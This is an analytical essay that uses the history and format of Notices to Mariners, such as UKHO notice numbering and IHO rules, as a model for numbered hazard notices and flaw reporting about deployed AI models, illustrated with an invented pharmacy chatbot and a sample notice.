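# Notices to Mariners as a model for safety notices about deployed AI systems

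## How charts are kept current, and what would be kept current in AI

A Notice to Mariners is a numbered official notice that corrects nautical charts and the books that go with them. Hydrographic offices, the government bodies that survey waters and publish charts, have issued such notices since the nineteenth century. The United States and Britain publish theirs every week, and many other countries do so less often. A nautical chart is a paper or digital map for navigating at sea that shows depths, coastline, buoys, lights, wrecks and other dangers. Ships use a chart for years after it is published, and their navigators correct it using the notices.

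Companies that release AI models publish documents with a similar purpose, describing what a model can do and where it is dangerous or unreliable. These documents can also go out of date, either because the company replaces the model or because somebody finds a fault that the testers missed. A business that built a product on the model is then working from an old description. Hydrographic offices have dealt with this sort of problem for nearly two centuries, which raises the question of how much of their method would apply to AI.

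### From a report to a corrected chart

*An Overview on How a Chart is Updated*, from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which charts US waters, gives the usual reasons a chart goes out of date. Engineers dredge channels and sometimes re-route them. The Coast Guard sets new buoys and removes old ones. Sand and silt build up on the bottom (shoaling), and surveyors find uncharted wrecks. A printed chart doesn't change to match, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which compiles the general US notice, points out that a ship's paper charts may be a decade old or more.

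When a buoy moves, a chart that was correct becomes wrong. A newly found wreck may have been there since before the chart was made, in which case the chart was always wrong. The navigator pencils in the correction the same way in both cases, but the difference matters much more for AI models.

The US Army Corps of Engineers routinely surveys dredged channels, including before and after dredging, and sends the results to NOAA. If a channel has silted up, NOAA cartographers decide whether the chart needs a correction. If it does, they prepare one and send it to the local Coast Guard district, which publishes it in a weekly Local Notice to Mariners covering only that district. They also send it to NGA for the general Notice to Mariners. The navigator then corrects the chart by hand with pencil, eraser and dividers, work that NOAA called tedious and error-prone.

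Other information enters the process at different points. The Coast Guard knows about its own buoys without outside reports, and port authorities and local boating groups can also report to it. For decades, NOAA has also run a programme in which members of a recreational boating association report places where the chart doesn't match actual conditions.

Not everything that NOAA learns goes into a notice. If its cartographers judge an item "critical", they send it out quickly. Otherwise it waits for the next edition, the next dated issue of the chart. This sorting still relies heavily on people reviewing changes by hand, as Arndt, Potnis and Sorokine report in *Electronic Navigational Chart Change Classification* (2026), and different analysts do not always sort alike. (They propose a machine-learning classifier for the job, which is AI serving the charts and so the reverse of the idea under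 examination.)

Chart users do the last step themselves. According to *Nautical Publications*, a chapter of the US government's manual *The American Practical Navigator*, they must decide which of their charts need correcting and should keep suitable records of the notices, which many ships do with a card for each chart. The same chapter asks mariners to report any discrepancy between the chart and what they observe, and each notice has a form for this at the back.

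Paper charts are now the smaller part of this work, at least in the United States. NOAA withdrew its last traditional paper chart on 5 December 2024, as it announced in *Best practices for creating and maintaining ENC-derived paper nautical charts* (2024). NOAA puts the full series at 1,007 charts. Britain still publishes paper charts, though Admiralty's *Important information about changes to chart presentation* explains that some now come directly from the electronic data. On a ship with electronic charts, the navigator loads an update file instead of correcting the chart by hand, but someone ashore must still learn of a shoal, assess it and publish the correction.

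### A remedy for slow charts

The British notices grew out of a backlog. Francis Beaufort, who became Hydrographer of the Royal Navy in 1829, allowed no chart out of the office until he had examined it personally, and he often demanded revisions. When he retired, a mass of material still awaited his approval. Morris (1995), in *The Royal Naval Hydrographic Service 1795-1995*, credits him with partly remedying these delays by publishing information that mariners could use to correct the charts they already had. This information appeared first in the *Nautical Magazine*, from 1832, and later separately as Notices to Mariners. The magazine's title page carried a statement, quoted in the Admiralty Hydrographic Department's *The Development of Admiralty Notices to Mariners and Radio Navigational Warnings* (1958), that there were no charts anywhere "so accurate and no directions so perfect" as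 to need no revision.

In the United States, Congress established a separate Hydrographic Office within the Navy Department in 1866. Gherardi records in *The Hydrographic Office of the U. S. Navy* that the office began publishing notices in 1869. The notices became weekly in 1886, and NGA, the office's successor, still publishes them weekly, in issues of about 100 pages. The UK Hydrographic Office (UKHO) also publishes its *Notices to Mariners* weekly, covering a worldwide series of charts.

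According to *Nautical Publications*, more than 60 countries produce both charts and notices. About a third of the notices come out weekly, another third monthly or bi-monthly, and the rest when there is something to report. Navigators correct a US chart only from US notices, and a foreign chart only from the notices of the office that issued it, because offices may measure positions from different reference points, so the same coordinates can mark different spots.

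### The duty to carry a corrected chart

The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), a treaty under the International Maritime Organization (IMO), requires navigators to make these corrections. Regulation 19 in IMO's *SOLAS Chapter V Safety of Navigation* (2002) requires ships to have charts for planning the voyage and following the ship's position, and accepts an electronic chart system if the ship has a back-up. Regulation 27 requires that the charts and publications necessary for the intended voyage, including Notices to Mariners, "shall be adequate and up to date".

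The chapter exempts warships and ships that sail only on the Great Lakes from this duty. Each national administration decides how far regulation 27 applies to fishing vessels, ships below 150 gross tonnage, and ships below 500 gross tonnage that make no international voyages. The duty covers only the charts needed for the voyage, so a ship bound for Rotterdam need not correct its charts of Chile.

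Regulation 9 of the same chapter commits governments to arrange surveys, publish charts and issue notices so that the charts stay current "as far as possible", a softer standard than the one for ships. Regulation 31 requires a master who meets a direct danger to navigation, such as a drifting derelict, to warn nearby ships and the authorities. Governments must then promptly pass the warning on. The treaty therefore places obligations on the ship that finds the danger, the state that hears of it, and ships that later sail the same waters.

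### A pharmacy chatbot

Suppose a chain of pharmacies wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about their medicines. It cannot train a model itself, so it pays for access to one that another company runs. That company, which trains the model or serves it to others, is the *provider*. The pharmacy chain is the *operator*, which builds the product, writes the chatbot's instructions and puts the chat window on its website. The *user* is the customer who wants to know whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. She probably does not know whose model is answering.

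The pharmacy's software has to specify the model by name, using either a snapshot's identifier or an alias. A *snapshot* is one fixed version of a model. An *alias* is a stable name that the provider can point to a different snapshot. With an alias, the pharmacy gets each new version without changing its code, but the chatbot can also start running on a different model when nobody at the pharmacy has done anything. tianpan.co's *Your Model Update Is a Breaking Change* (2026), a post on a personal blog, describes a hypothetical case: a vendor makes a "minor refresh" behind an alias on a Tuesday, and by Thursday four customer companies are dealing with incidents, though none of them deployed code that week and their dashboards show normal speed and error rates. The example is not evidence of how often such incidents happen, but it shows why an operator's ordinary monitoring could miss one.

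When the provider releases a model, it may publish a *system card*, an account of the model's tested abilities, hazards and safeguards. A *known hazard* is a documented way the model can cause harm or fail in a stated use. For example, the card might report that the model sometimes gives adult doses when asked about a child. The pharmacy reads this and adds a rule that sends every question about children's doses to a human pharmacist, just as a ship's navigator uses a chart to avoid a marked rock.

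### The model as water

The starting analogy treats the model as the water, the system card as the chart, the operator as the navigator and the user as a passenger. The counterpart of a Notice to Mariners would be a *hazard notice* (not an established term), which would alert operators to changes in a model's known hazards and correct the system card to match.

Parts of the comparison fit well. A navigator cannot see the bottom and relies on depths that someone else measured. The pharmacy is in the same position with the model and relies on the provider's test results. Both kinds of measurement are samples. A surveyor with a lead line measured the depth at separate points and could miss a rock between them, and a tester tries a finite number of prompts on a model that will receive millions of others. When a chart shows no hazard or a test report lists no failure, there may be none, or nobody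 may have checked.

The analogy is weak in one respect that will need much more attention. A hydrographic office charts a sea it didn't make, but an AI provider makes the model, tests it and writes the model card. The provider can also replace the model while the pharmacy's customers are typing.

How much that matters depends on what has happened. Three situations need separate treatment:

1. **A discovered hazard.** The pharmacy has used the same snapshot since March. In June a researcher finds that the model confuses two drugs with similar names. It did so in March as well, but nobody knew. This is the wreck that was always there.
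2. **An announced change.** The provider tells its customers that on 1 September the alias will point to a new snapshot, and describes what will be different. The pharmacy has time to run its own tests before that date, or to stay on the old snapshot if the provider still offers it.
3. **A silent change.** The provider makes a change that materially affects how the deployed system behaves, and does not disclose it against a named version and date. Perhaps the model used to ask for the patient's age before discussing a dose, and now it doesn't. The card reads as it did before.

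Marine notices look best suited to discovered hazards, since the provider has only to learn of the fault and pass it on. The treaty also offers a precedent for announced changes. Regulation 13 of the IMO text covers position-fixing systems, the radio transmissions from which a ship's receiver works out where it is. Governments are to avoid, as far as possible, changes that could disrupt the receivers aboard, and may make them only after "timely and adequate notice". These signals are arguably a closer match for a hosted model than the sea is, because somebody transmits them and can alter them.

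A change can be silent even if the provider announces it. If a provider posts about "improvements" without giving a version or date, and they materially alter behaviour, the change is still silent because the pharmacy cannot tell from the post whether its own chatbot has them. Silent changes can also occur outside the model. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, include changes to data pipelines, thresholds, software dependencies and interfaces where these can alter the outputs or how people ought to read them.

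### Published parts, and what is constructed

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to apply Notices to Mariners to AI. A scheme of hazard notices for AI would therefore combine ideas published by people who were solving other problems.

One of them, Microsoft's interface design principle *Notify users about changes*, advises designers to tell users about major model updates so that they can adjust their expectations. It gives the example of a fitness tracker that has become better at counting steps uphill. There the notice goes to the person wearing the tracker, but in the pharmacy's case it would have to reach the operator first, because only the operator can change the chatbot's rules.

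MIT News' *Should we label AI systems like prescription drugs* presents Marzyeh Ghassemi's case for labeling AI systems in health care with warnings and adverse reactions, as on a pill bottle. But such a label is like a chart as first printed, and someone still has to correct the copies already in use.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes a rule for when government agencies that use AI to make decisions should give notice of a model change. If a change is "material", meaning that it significantly affects outcomes, reasoning or the people affected, the agency should have to update its file on the system, give notice and explain the expected impact. Minor adjustments would be exempt, because full procedure for each of them would freeze deployment. However, the duty falls on the agency, which can hardly give notice of a change that its supplier has not told it about.

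The closest published proposal is by Ferrario and Hatherley. It addresses "update opacity", Hatherley's earlier term for when the same input now gives a different output and even an expert user cannot say why. They argue that disclosing every update would overwhelm users with detail, that disclosing nothing would undermine any justified reliance on the system, and that stopping updates would leave it unfit for changing conditions. They propose thresholds to separate background changes from those people need to know about. Their concept covers both announced and silent changes, but not newly discovered hazards, where the output has not changed but was always wrong. Marine notices cover such hazards every week.

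They also distinguish several ways in which information about a change can fail to help a user, and these correspond closely to breaks in the marine chain. There may be no usable record of the change, as with a shoal that nobody has surveyed. The record may exist but be out of the user's reach, like a notice that never got to the ship. Or the user may receive it but lack the time or training to apply it; their example is a clinician who has access to the update documentation but no realistic chance of reading it during acute care. Hydrographic offices guard against the second failure by numbering their notices, so that a navigator can see when one is missing. The ship's crew guards against the third by recording which corrections they have actually made.

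## What a notice contains and how a missing one is noticed

A notice gives its own number and, for each chart it permanently corrects, the number of the previous notice for that chart, which lets a reader detect a missing notice. Notice 2253, in the 23 May weekly edition of UKHO's *ADMIRALTY Notices to Mariners* (2024), is a typical example. It corrects two charts of the lower Thames.

### A notice for the Thames

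The heading is "2253* ENGLAND - East Coast - Depths." UKHO numbers its notices in a single worldwide sequence that restarts each year, so the full number, 2253/24, includes the year. The asterisk means the information did not come from another country's notice. A navigator bound for Singapore can see from the place and subject that the notice doesn't matter to them.

The next line gives the source, the Port of London Authority, which manages the tidal Thames. The line below it lists the chart's number, 1185, its number in an international series, the entry "previous update 2038/24", and the reference system for its positions. In the first pair of corrections, the navigator inserts a depth of 10.8 metres at 51° 30.03′ N, 0° 36.42′ E, and deletes a depth of 13.1 metres just north-west of it. After three more pairs like this, the notice repeats the corrections for a second chart, 5606_8, with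 that chart's previous update.

Each new depth is 1.2 to 2.3 metres shallower than the one it replaces. Charts give depths at roughly the lowest tide. At that tide, a ship drawing 11 metres would have had about two metres to spare over the old 13.1-metre sounding, but would touch bottom at the new one.

The notice gives no edition date for chart 1185 because the previous update shows which version of the chart the notice corrects. If a notice is the first since a new edition, UKHO prints the date of that edition instead of a previous update. Notice 2230, for example, has "New Edition 05/10/2023" for chart 5607_3. A navigator whose copy has an earlier date needs the new edition before applying the correction.

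Much of this layout is international. National charting offices coordinate their work through the International Hydrographic Organization, which asked them in draft rules (IHO, 2009) to keep the items in a constant order and use a standard set of instruction words. UKHO uses insert, delete, replace, amend and move. Positions on charts at scales between 1:25,000 and 1:250,000 are given to a hundredth of a minute, about 19 metres of latitude. For corrections involving more than about ten points, the organisation suggested a "block", a printed patch that the navigator sticks over the old part of the chart. All 45 member states that replied supported the rules (IHO, 2010), and the organisation adopted them with small changes. The rules are guidance, and the United States said that its own practice on patch size differed.

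### Permanent, temporary and preliminary notices

Notice 2253 is permanent, so its corrections stay on the chart until a later notice or a new chart edition replaces them. The same weekly edition contains a temporary notice for chart 1185, numbered 2273(T)/24. It gives three positions of unexploded ordnance found in the Thames Estuary and advises ships to stay 100 metres away while the port investigates whether to remove it. The navigator marks a temporary notice on the chart in pencil and rubs out the marks when the office cancels the notice.

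Preliminary notices, marked (P), give early warning of something that the office cannot yet chart properly, for example because the details are incomplete or a new edition is only weeks away. The IHO also recommends them for large planned changes, such as a new traffic scheme, once the details are final but no more than six months before they take effect. Mariners mark preliminary notices on the chart in pencil too.

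UKHO's edition of 23 May shows several ways a notice can end. A new edition of a chart of Corsican ports cancelled 1072(P)/24. Permanent notice 2300, which charts submarine cables off Papua, cancelled 4195(P)/16. A later temporary notice about measuring instruments off Poland replaced 5098(T)/22. Cancellation can also be partial. The new edition of the Bristol chart removed that chart from the list for 1153(P)/24 without cancelling the notice.

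A new edition of a chart does not always incorporate every notice in force. When UKHO published a new edition of chart 2048, covering part of the Baltic, it listed four temporary notices that still applied, the oldest from 2021. IHO's draft says that a temporary notice should usually last no more than 12 months, but notice 5227(T)/18 still affected a chart of Sulawesi after about six years. The draft also advises against issuing a temporary notice if the office is unlikely to hear when the situation ends, because it would not know when to cancel the notice.

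### What the numbering can and cannot show

Because UKHO's sequence covers the whole world, the notice numbers for any one chart have large jumps. Three successive notices for chart 5607_4, on the English east coast, are 2107, 2230 and 2269. A navigator who has 2107 and 2269 cannot tell from the numbers alone whether there was a notice between them, but the previous-update entry in 2269 lists 2230 for that chart. Some offices avoid the problem by including the chart number and a periodical number in the notice number, which IHO also accepts.

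Take an invented chart, number 9001, whose current edition dates from 5 February 2026. It has received three permanent notices:

| Notice | Correction | Previous update |
|---|---|---|
| 410/26 | Insert a wreck | New Edition 05/02/2026 |
| 1120/26 | Move a buoy | 410/26 |
| 1875/26 | Insert a depth of 6.2 metres | 1120/26 |

Suppose notice 1120 never reaches the ship. Notice 1875 lists 1120 as the previous update, but the last notice applied to the chart was 410, so the navigator knows to request 1120. If 410 is missing too, the navigator will find its number listed in 1120.

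Suppose only 1875 is missing. The navigator has 410 and 1120, each with the right predecessor, and nothing aboard refers to 1875, so the chart looks fully corrected. The next notice for chart 9001 will reveal the gap, but it may not come for months, and until then the chart will lack the 6.2-metre depth.

To find a missing last notice, the navigator needs a list from outside the chain. UKHO publishes one, the Cumulative List, each January and July. If 1875 came out in May, the July list would show it as the latest notice for the chart. If a notice is lost just after a list appears, the navigator might not find out for almost six months without checking elsewhere. UKHO also has an online database that anyone can search by chart number, so a ship with an internet connection can avoid most of that delay. The US equivalent of the Cumulative List is the Summary of Corrections, published in five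 regional volumes. According to *Nautical Publications*, a navigator with the right volume and all later notices can correct any chart, regardless of when it was printed.

Temporary notices are not part of the chain of previous-update references. Notice 2273(T), on the unexploded ordnance, has no previous-update entry, and the permanent notices around it refer back only to other permanent notices or to editions, so a navigator who never receives it will see no gap. Offices therefore publish lists of the temporary and preliminary notices in force. Under IHO's draft, these lists should appear monthly if the notices are weekly.

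The absence of a radio warning is also ambiguous. Britain broadcasts warnings of naval gunnery and submarine exercises. Until December 2023 it also broadcast reports that no hazardous operations were taking place, but UKHO notes that these have ended. A crew that hears nothing now has less to help it tell whether no exercises are under way or its receiver is faulty.

All of these checks concern notices that an office has issued. A wreck that nobody has reported leaves no gap in the numbers.

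### Who supplies the information

The source lines in that weekly edition show how varied the suppliers are. Port authorities provided many of the British depths. Norfolk Seaweed and the salmon farmer Mowi Scotland supplied details of marine farms, and the coastguard supplied an approximate position for a wreck. The vessel *Northern Storm* supplied depths off the Lancashire coast. Many other notices repeat foreign ones, such as a Russian notice of two wrecks in the Barents Sea. Relaying can be slow. A correction for French Polynesia came partly from a French notice of the previous year.

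Mariners report what they find on form H102, which has separate versions for port information and satellite positions. UKHO asks them to report new or suspected dangers immediately. It withdrew its reporting app in March 2024 but kept the forms.

Offices trust some of these suppliers more than others, and the IHO sets out how to weigh them. An office should normally accept a foreign office's notices for that office's own waters, and a port authority's surveys if experience has shown them to be reliable. A ship's report alone should not normally lead to a permanent correction. The office judges a private individual's report on its merits and passes it to the country that charts those waters. When nobody can resolve a conflict between sources, the office has to make a judgement and record its reasons.

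A charting office may take new depths from surveys that oil companies and cable layers commission for their own purposes. But it must not use such a survey to disprove a critical sounding, which is the least depth near a route that ships might take. Adding a danger to a chart takes less evidence than removing one, presumably because a missing shoal can wreck a ship, while a false one only causes a detour.

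### Reporting a hazard in an AI model

AI has no universally used equivalent of form H102. Participants at a 2024 workshop on outside evaluation of AI called for standardised flaw reports, disclosure programmes and better ways to share findings, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. The workshop led to a 2025 paper with Shayne Longpre as first author.

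*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Three of the systems accept anonymous reports. Their forms range from seven fields to 53 and differ in what they count as reportable. The paper found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even where the same flaw could plausibly affect a competitor's model. Under IHO rules, by contrast, charting offices are to send their notices immediately on publication to other offices that need them.

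The survey also found a problem with how reports identify the system. Developers said that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, the version, how the person reached it (a website, the developer's programming interface or another company's product) and the location. Most forms ask only for the model's name, or leave the rest to an open text box, which is like reporting a rock "in the Thames" without giving its position. Even the sample report that Longpre and colleagues print gives only "GPT-3.5-Turbo" as the version, with no snapshot identifier.

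The pharmacy's customer doesn't know whose model answered her, so she can report a wrong dose only to the pharmacy. The pharmacy would have to add the technical details and pass the report on. An operator like the pharmacy therefore has to send reports as well as receive notices.

FLARE-AI, the same team's system, is the nearest thing to a common reporting form. It opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has already occurred, whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, and whether child sexual abuse material is involved. If such material is involved, the form directs the person to the proper authorities. Six fields are compulsory, and the longest version has about 30. The software then produces a machine-readable report that the person can download or send to several developers, coordinating bodies and databases at once. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built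 One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that filing separately with a dozen organisations could take a day or more. When the team released FLARE-AI on 1 July 2026, it was a working demonstration, and only a few organisations received reports directly.

The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects, also has a platform, called SAFE. *Linux Foundation представила SAFE* (Antipov, 2026) reported in August that SAFE would share AI incidents and near misses in the format of RFCs, the numbered documents that define internet protocols. An RFC's header lists any earlier RFC that it updates or replaces. If SAFE's reports do the same, they will have a form of previous-update entry.

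Open channels also attract poor reports. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, split its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws, into public and private schemes after a flood of AI-generated reports, according to Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*. A mariner who fills in an H102 has usually been to the place, but someone reporting a model flaw can generate a hundred plausible reports in an afternoon, and the recipient must test each one to find the real ones. The IHO's rule that a single ship's report needs corroboration would be more necessary here than at sea, and would take more work to follow.

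### When the provider publishes notices about its own product

An AI provider that publishes a hazard notice is announcing a fault in something it sells, so it may delay the notice, word it mildly, or decide that the behaviour isn't a fault. UKHO loses no sales by reporting that a channel is shallow. This difference looks like a serious objection to using marine notices as a model.

Marine notices also rely on interested parties, so the objection that AI providers have a stake in their own notices is somewhat weaker than it looks. The Port of London Authority charges ships that use the river, and notice 2253 makes part of that river less attractive to deep-draught ships. Navigators have some protection because the port supplies the depth while a separate body assesses and publishes it. An AI provider usually supplies, assesses and publishes the information itself. An interested source is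 tolerable at sea, and might be tolerable with AI models too if someone other than the provider had the final say on publication.

A provider can also find out things that outsiders can't. After a report of wrong doses, it can search its logs for similar conversations, run thousands of test questions overnight, and work out which other snapshots share the faulty component. Excluding the provider would make the notices worse. As a compromise, the provider could take a role like the port's and supply the evidence, while an outside body decides what to publish.

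The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon is the closest to such a body. It handles reports of software vulnerabilities and already accepts reports from FLARE-AI. According to the university, its experts review these reports, arrange disclosure with the affected companies where warranted, and can issue numbered identifiers and vulnerability notes to inform software vendors and users. However, Longpre and colleagues list its scope as vulnerabilities, and a wrong dose doesn't fit that category well. For example, the *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, which evaluates AI models, defines a security vulnerability as something that malicious actors could exploit and that has a specific, feasible technical fix. Transluce gives developers advance warning of these, but puts most problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category, "behavioral flaws". A dosage error would fall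 into that second category because it needs no attacker and may have no simple fix.

That distinction affects how soon a notice can come out. A notice about a security hole may have to wait for the fix, because publishing it earlier may help attackers. There is less reason to delay a notice about a dosage error, which mostly helps pharmacies. In this respect it is more like a notice giving the position of a rock, which doesn't make the rock more dangerous.

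Outsiders also have trouble checking an AI notice later. Any ship with an echo sounder can measure a depth again, but Longpre and colleagues point out that users of hosted software often cannot see which version they have, and may be unable to reproduce a problem after the company fixes it. A report therefore needs to include the exact questions and answers, the date, and the model snapshot from the time of discovery. Outside testers also need permission to test, which terms of service may deny, and some proof of which model they are testing.

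Disputes over whether something is a flaw need an independent judge. At a public testing event during the DEF CON 32 hacker conference, participants received a model card stating the model's purpose and submitted reports with statistical evidence, and an independent panel handled disputes. This suggests that a precise system card helps both sides of a dispute, because they can compare the behaviour against it.

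The IHO's asymmetrical rule about critical soundings also suits AI notices. An outside report with reasonable evidence could be enough to open a preliminary hazard notice, but an independent party would have to repeat the tests before the notice could be closed, even if the provider said the fault was fixed. No published AI scheme appears to contain such a rule. Its drawback is that a provider that had fixed the fault would still be subject to an outdated warning until the retest.

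### A hazard notice filled in

The sample notice below combines the fields of notice 2253 with the details that developers told Longpre and colleagues they need. The provider, the model and the test results are invented. The notice is number 17/26 in the provider's own sequence and is dated 12 June 2026.

| Field | Closest marine entry | Entry for the invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Chart number | halyard-3-2026-03-02 |
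| Layer affected | Panel of a chart, loosely | The model itself. The fault appears without operator instructions and with all tools switched off. |
| Hazard | The feature to insert | When a question gives body weight in pounds, the model sometimes treats the number as kilograms. The dose is then about 2.2 times too high. |
| Uses affected | None; the navigator judges from the position | Any product that answers questions about weight-based doses, especially for children. |
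| Evidence | Source | A pharmacist reported the fault on 4 June. The provider then asked 400 questions with weights in pounds and found the error in 28 answers. It found none in 400 questions with weights in kilograms. |
| Action | Insert, delete, replace, amend or move | Insert this hazard in the medical section of the system card. Operators: convert weights to kilograms before they reach the model, or send these questions to a pharmacist. |
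| Expiry | Permanent, (T) or (P) | No fixed date. In force until a later notice cancels it or the provider withdraws the snapshot. Review on 1 September 2026. |
| Previous notice | Previous update | 11/26 |

A 44-pound child weighs about 20 kilograms. At 15 milligrams of paracetamol per kilogram, the right dose is 300 milligrams, but a model that reads 44 as kilograms gives 660. The pharmacy already sends questions about children's doses to a human, but that rule might miss a parent who writes only "how much for 44 pounds?", because the question doesn't mention a child. The notice therefore describes the circumstances in which the error occurs, rather than only warning about medical questions in general.

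The layer field has no good equivalent at sea. Besides the model, a hosted product usually includes the provider's hidden instructions, safety filters, search tools, and the software that serves the answers. If the pounds error came from a faulty conversion tool, it could affect every snapshot that used the tool, and the provider could introduce or remove the error without changing any snapshot's name. An operator that had switched the tool off could ignore the notice.

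The evidence field needs numbers because the model doesn't fail every time. An error in 28 of 400 answers is 7 per cent, and with that many trials the true rate probably lies between about 5 and 10 per cent. The result for kilograms is also uncertain. If a tester sees no failures in *n* independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. For 400 trials this is 0.75 per cent, so a pharmacy chain that handles 10,000 such questions a month could get as many as 75 wrong answers, which would still be consistent with the test. These figures assume that the test questions resemble the ones customers ask.

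The action field combines an instruction with advice, which a marine office would separate. The instruction to insert the hazard in the system card is an exact edit, like inserting a depth. The advice to operators, like the 100-metre distance in the notice about unexploded ordnance, suggests a precaution and leaves the operator to decide how to follow it.

Instead of waiting until 12 June, the provider could have issued a preliminary notice, 16(P)/26, on 5 June, when it had one pharmacist's report and a few bad answers. That notice would have advised operators to check weight-based doses while the provider ran the tests, and Notice 17/26 would then have cancelled it. The next section discusses how much evidence each kind of notice should require.

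If the fault also affected an older snapshot, the same notice would have a second entry listing the previous notice for that snapshot, just as notice 2253 has separate entries for its two charts. An operator could then check only the chain of notices for the snapshot it uses.

New snapshots are harder to handle because a provider may serve an old snapshot alongside a new one for months, whereas a new edition of a chart normally cancels the old one. Hydrographic offices do occasionally keep two editions in use. When a new traffic scheme is about to take effect, IHO recommends publishing the new edition four to eight weeks early and keeping the old one in use until the change, with an X in front of its number to avoid confusion. Until then, the office must issue safety corrections for both. Under the same rule, notice 17/26 would stay in force for the March snapshot after an August one appeared.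 The provider would also have to state in the August snapshot's system card whether the notice still applied to that snapshot, as UKHO did with the four temporary notices for its Baltic chart.

An operator that missed notice 17/26 would have the same problem as the navigator without notice 1875, because nothing it held would refer to the missing notice. The provider would need to publish a list of the notices in force for each snapshot, including temporary and preliminary ones. The pharmacy's software could check this list every morning, so a lost notice would stay hidden for a day at most, compared with up to six months for a ship that relies on the printed list. The provider should update the list's date every day, even when nothing else has changed. Otherwise the pharmacy could not tell whether there were no new hazards or the list had stopped updating.

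## Which changes deserve a notice, and who should receive it

Hydrographic offices learn of far more changes than they announce. In section B-600 of S-4, its chart specifications, the IHO warns that if offices sent out every change at once, the quantity and complexity would overload most people who correct paper charts. NOAA and other offices should therefore save what is "merely desirable" for the next edition. An AI provider that adjusts a model or its surrounding software several times a month would face the same choice.

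### Sorting changes by danger

Under B-600, an office assesses how much danger each new item could pose to life, vessels, property and the environment. That danger depends on who uses the waters. The master of a large merchant ship cares about traffic routes and deep channels. A yacht owner may care more about shallows that the merchant ship would never enter. Fishermen and submariners look out for hazards on the sea floor, such as a wreck 40 metres down that can snag a trawler's net but is no danger to a tanker.

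S-4 includes sample criteria so that an office's decisions are consistent. These are its guide figures for depths:

| Depth | Change that normally warrants a notice |
|---|---|
| 0 to 10 metres | At least 0.5 metres shallower than charted (0.3 metres at berths) |
| 10 to 31 metres | At least 1 metre shallower |
| 31 to 200 metres | About 5 per cent shallower, or any new danger |
| 200 to 800 metres | About 10 per cent shallower, or any new danger |

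The figures come from the 2018 edition, and IHO (2026) has since adopted a newer one. Above 31 metres, they apply to critical soundings and to controlling depths, which set the maximum draught of ships that can enter a port. The corrections in UKHO's Thames notice are all 1.2 metres or more, which is large enough to qualify.

Some items have other thresholds. A change in the range of a light generally needs a notice if it exceeds five miles. There is no minimum for a new or moved buoy. In a port under construction, where details change constantly, the office can print "Port Development" on the chart with an explanatory note and issue fewer notices. A provider could similarly give a preview model a standing warning that its behaviour changes often.

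The depth criteria mostly concern water that is shallower than charted, and notices about deeper water can usually wait. In busy channels where ships have little water under the keel, however, the IHO wants offices to delete dangers that have been removed or conclusively disproved, because a navigator who steers around a wreck that isn't there may endanger the ship or others. An outdated AI warning can also do harm. If the pharmacy keeps sending every question about pounds to a pharmacist after the provider has fixed the fault, customers with urgent questions wait longer.

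When an office deletes a beacon on a rock from a chart, it must check the original survey to see whether the rock now needs its own symbol. Similarly, if a provider removes a safety filter that blocked wrong drug doses, the model may still produce them, and the system card may never have mentioned the fault because the filter hid it.

### How much evidence each kind of notice needs

IHO's rule is that a ship's report alone should not normally lead to a permanent correction, but an office can accept one if the vessel or its master is known to be reliable, the ship is the only source in a remote area, or the information is particularly significant. It can also accept a report of a shoal that nobody is likely to confirm, preferably with an unambiguous echo-sounder trace. An earlier IHO draft said that notices of shoals and other dangers should not normally wait for precise details.

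A saved conversation would be the AI equivalent of an echo-sounder trace. Under the scheme proposed here, one from a credible person would be enough for a preliminary hazard notice if the possible harm were serious. A permanent notice would need repeated tests with counts, such as the 28 errors in 400 answers in the invented notice 17/26.

The IHO's exception for remote areas would matter most for languages that few testers speak. A second person might never report a fault in the model's Tigrinya answers, so a provider that insisted on corroboration might never publish a notice about it. The provider could instead pay a Tigrinya speaker to repeat the test.

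Planned changes should be confirmed before they get a permanent notice. A hydrographic office normally wants confirmation that a new harbour wall is complete before charting it permanently, because the finished wall may differ from the plan. Similarly, a provider's announcement of a new model snapshot justifies a preliminary notice, but the permanent notice should be based on tests of the snapshot that customers receive.

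### General, local and radio notices

The United States publishes separate notices for different audiences. NOAA's *Differences Between NM and LNM* describes the general notice as written for deep-draught vessels, including those arriving from overseas. The local notice serves every vessel in a Coast Guard district, from container ships to pleasure boats on inland waterways, and carries temporary items that the general notice omits.

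According to NOAA, more than 95 per cent of the chart updates in the general US notice and its Canadian counterpart had already appeared in a local notice. The figure doesn't measure how much earlier they appeared. The rest include occasional reports that military units send straight to NGA. In those cases, NOAA may first learn of a change to its own chart from NGA's notice.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Local Notice to Mariners* calls for each Coast Guard district to publish notices weekly, or more often if necessary. The U.S. Coast Guard's *New interactive Local Notice to Mariners website announced* (2024) described an online map whose notices refresh every 15 minutes, and said that weekly files would end. However, the Coast Guard still publishes weekly copies and links to them on its website. Its *Local Notice to Mariners for Heartland (Gulf) District* (2026), dated 19 August, lists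 a destroyed channel light and four missing breakwater lights, among other faults.

A mariner can choose which kinds of information the map displays, such as hazards, bridges, construction or naval activity, and can print a list for one voyage. The map shows current information, while the weekly copy records what the Coast Guard had published by a particular date. An AI operator would need both current notices and dated copies, since after a bad answer it has to use the dated copies to establish what the provider had disclosed at the time.

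Offices broadcast warnings of the most urgent dangers by radio, because neither format is fast enough. A radio warning doesn't correct the chart directly. Under the IHO's drafts, the office must later put the information into a temporary or permanent notice, unless it applies only very briefly. An office must not issue a temporary notice if the danger will have passed before the notice reaches ships.

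The pharmacy would need something like a radio warning if the chatbot began showing customers other people's prescriptions. The software that checks the provider's list every morning could detect the problem almost a day late. The provider should send an alert straight to whoever can switch the chatbot off, then publish a numbered notice to put the fault on the permanent record.

### What would count as a district

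A Coast Guard district is an area of water. Its AI equivalent is harder to define because the same model can behave differently, or be available for different periods, depending on how a customer accesses it.

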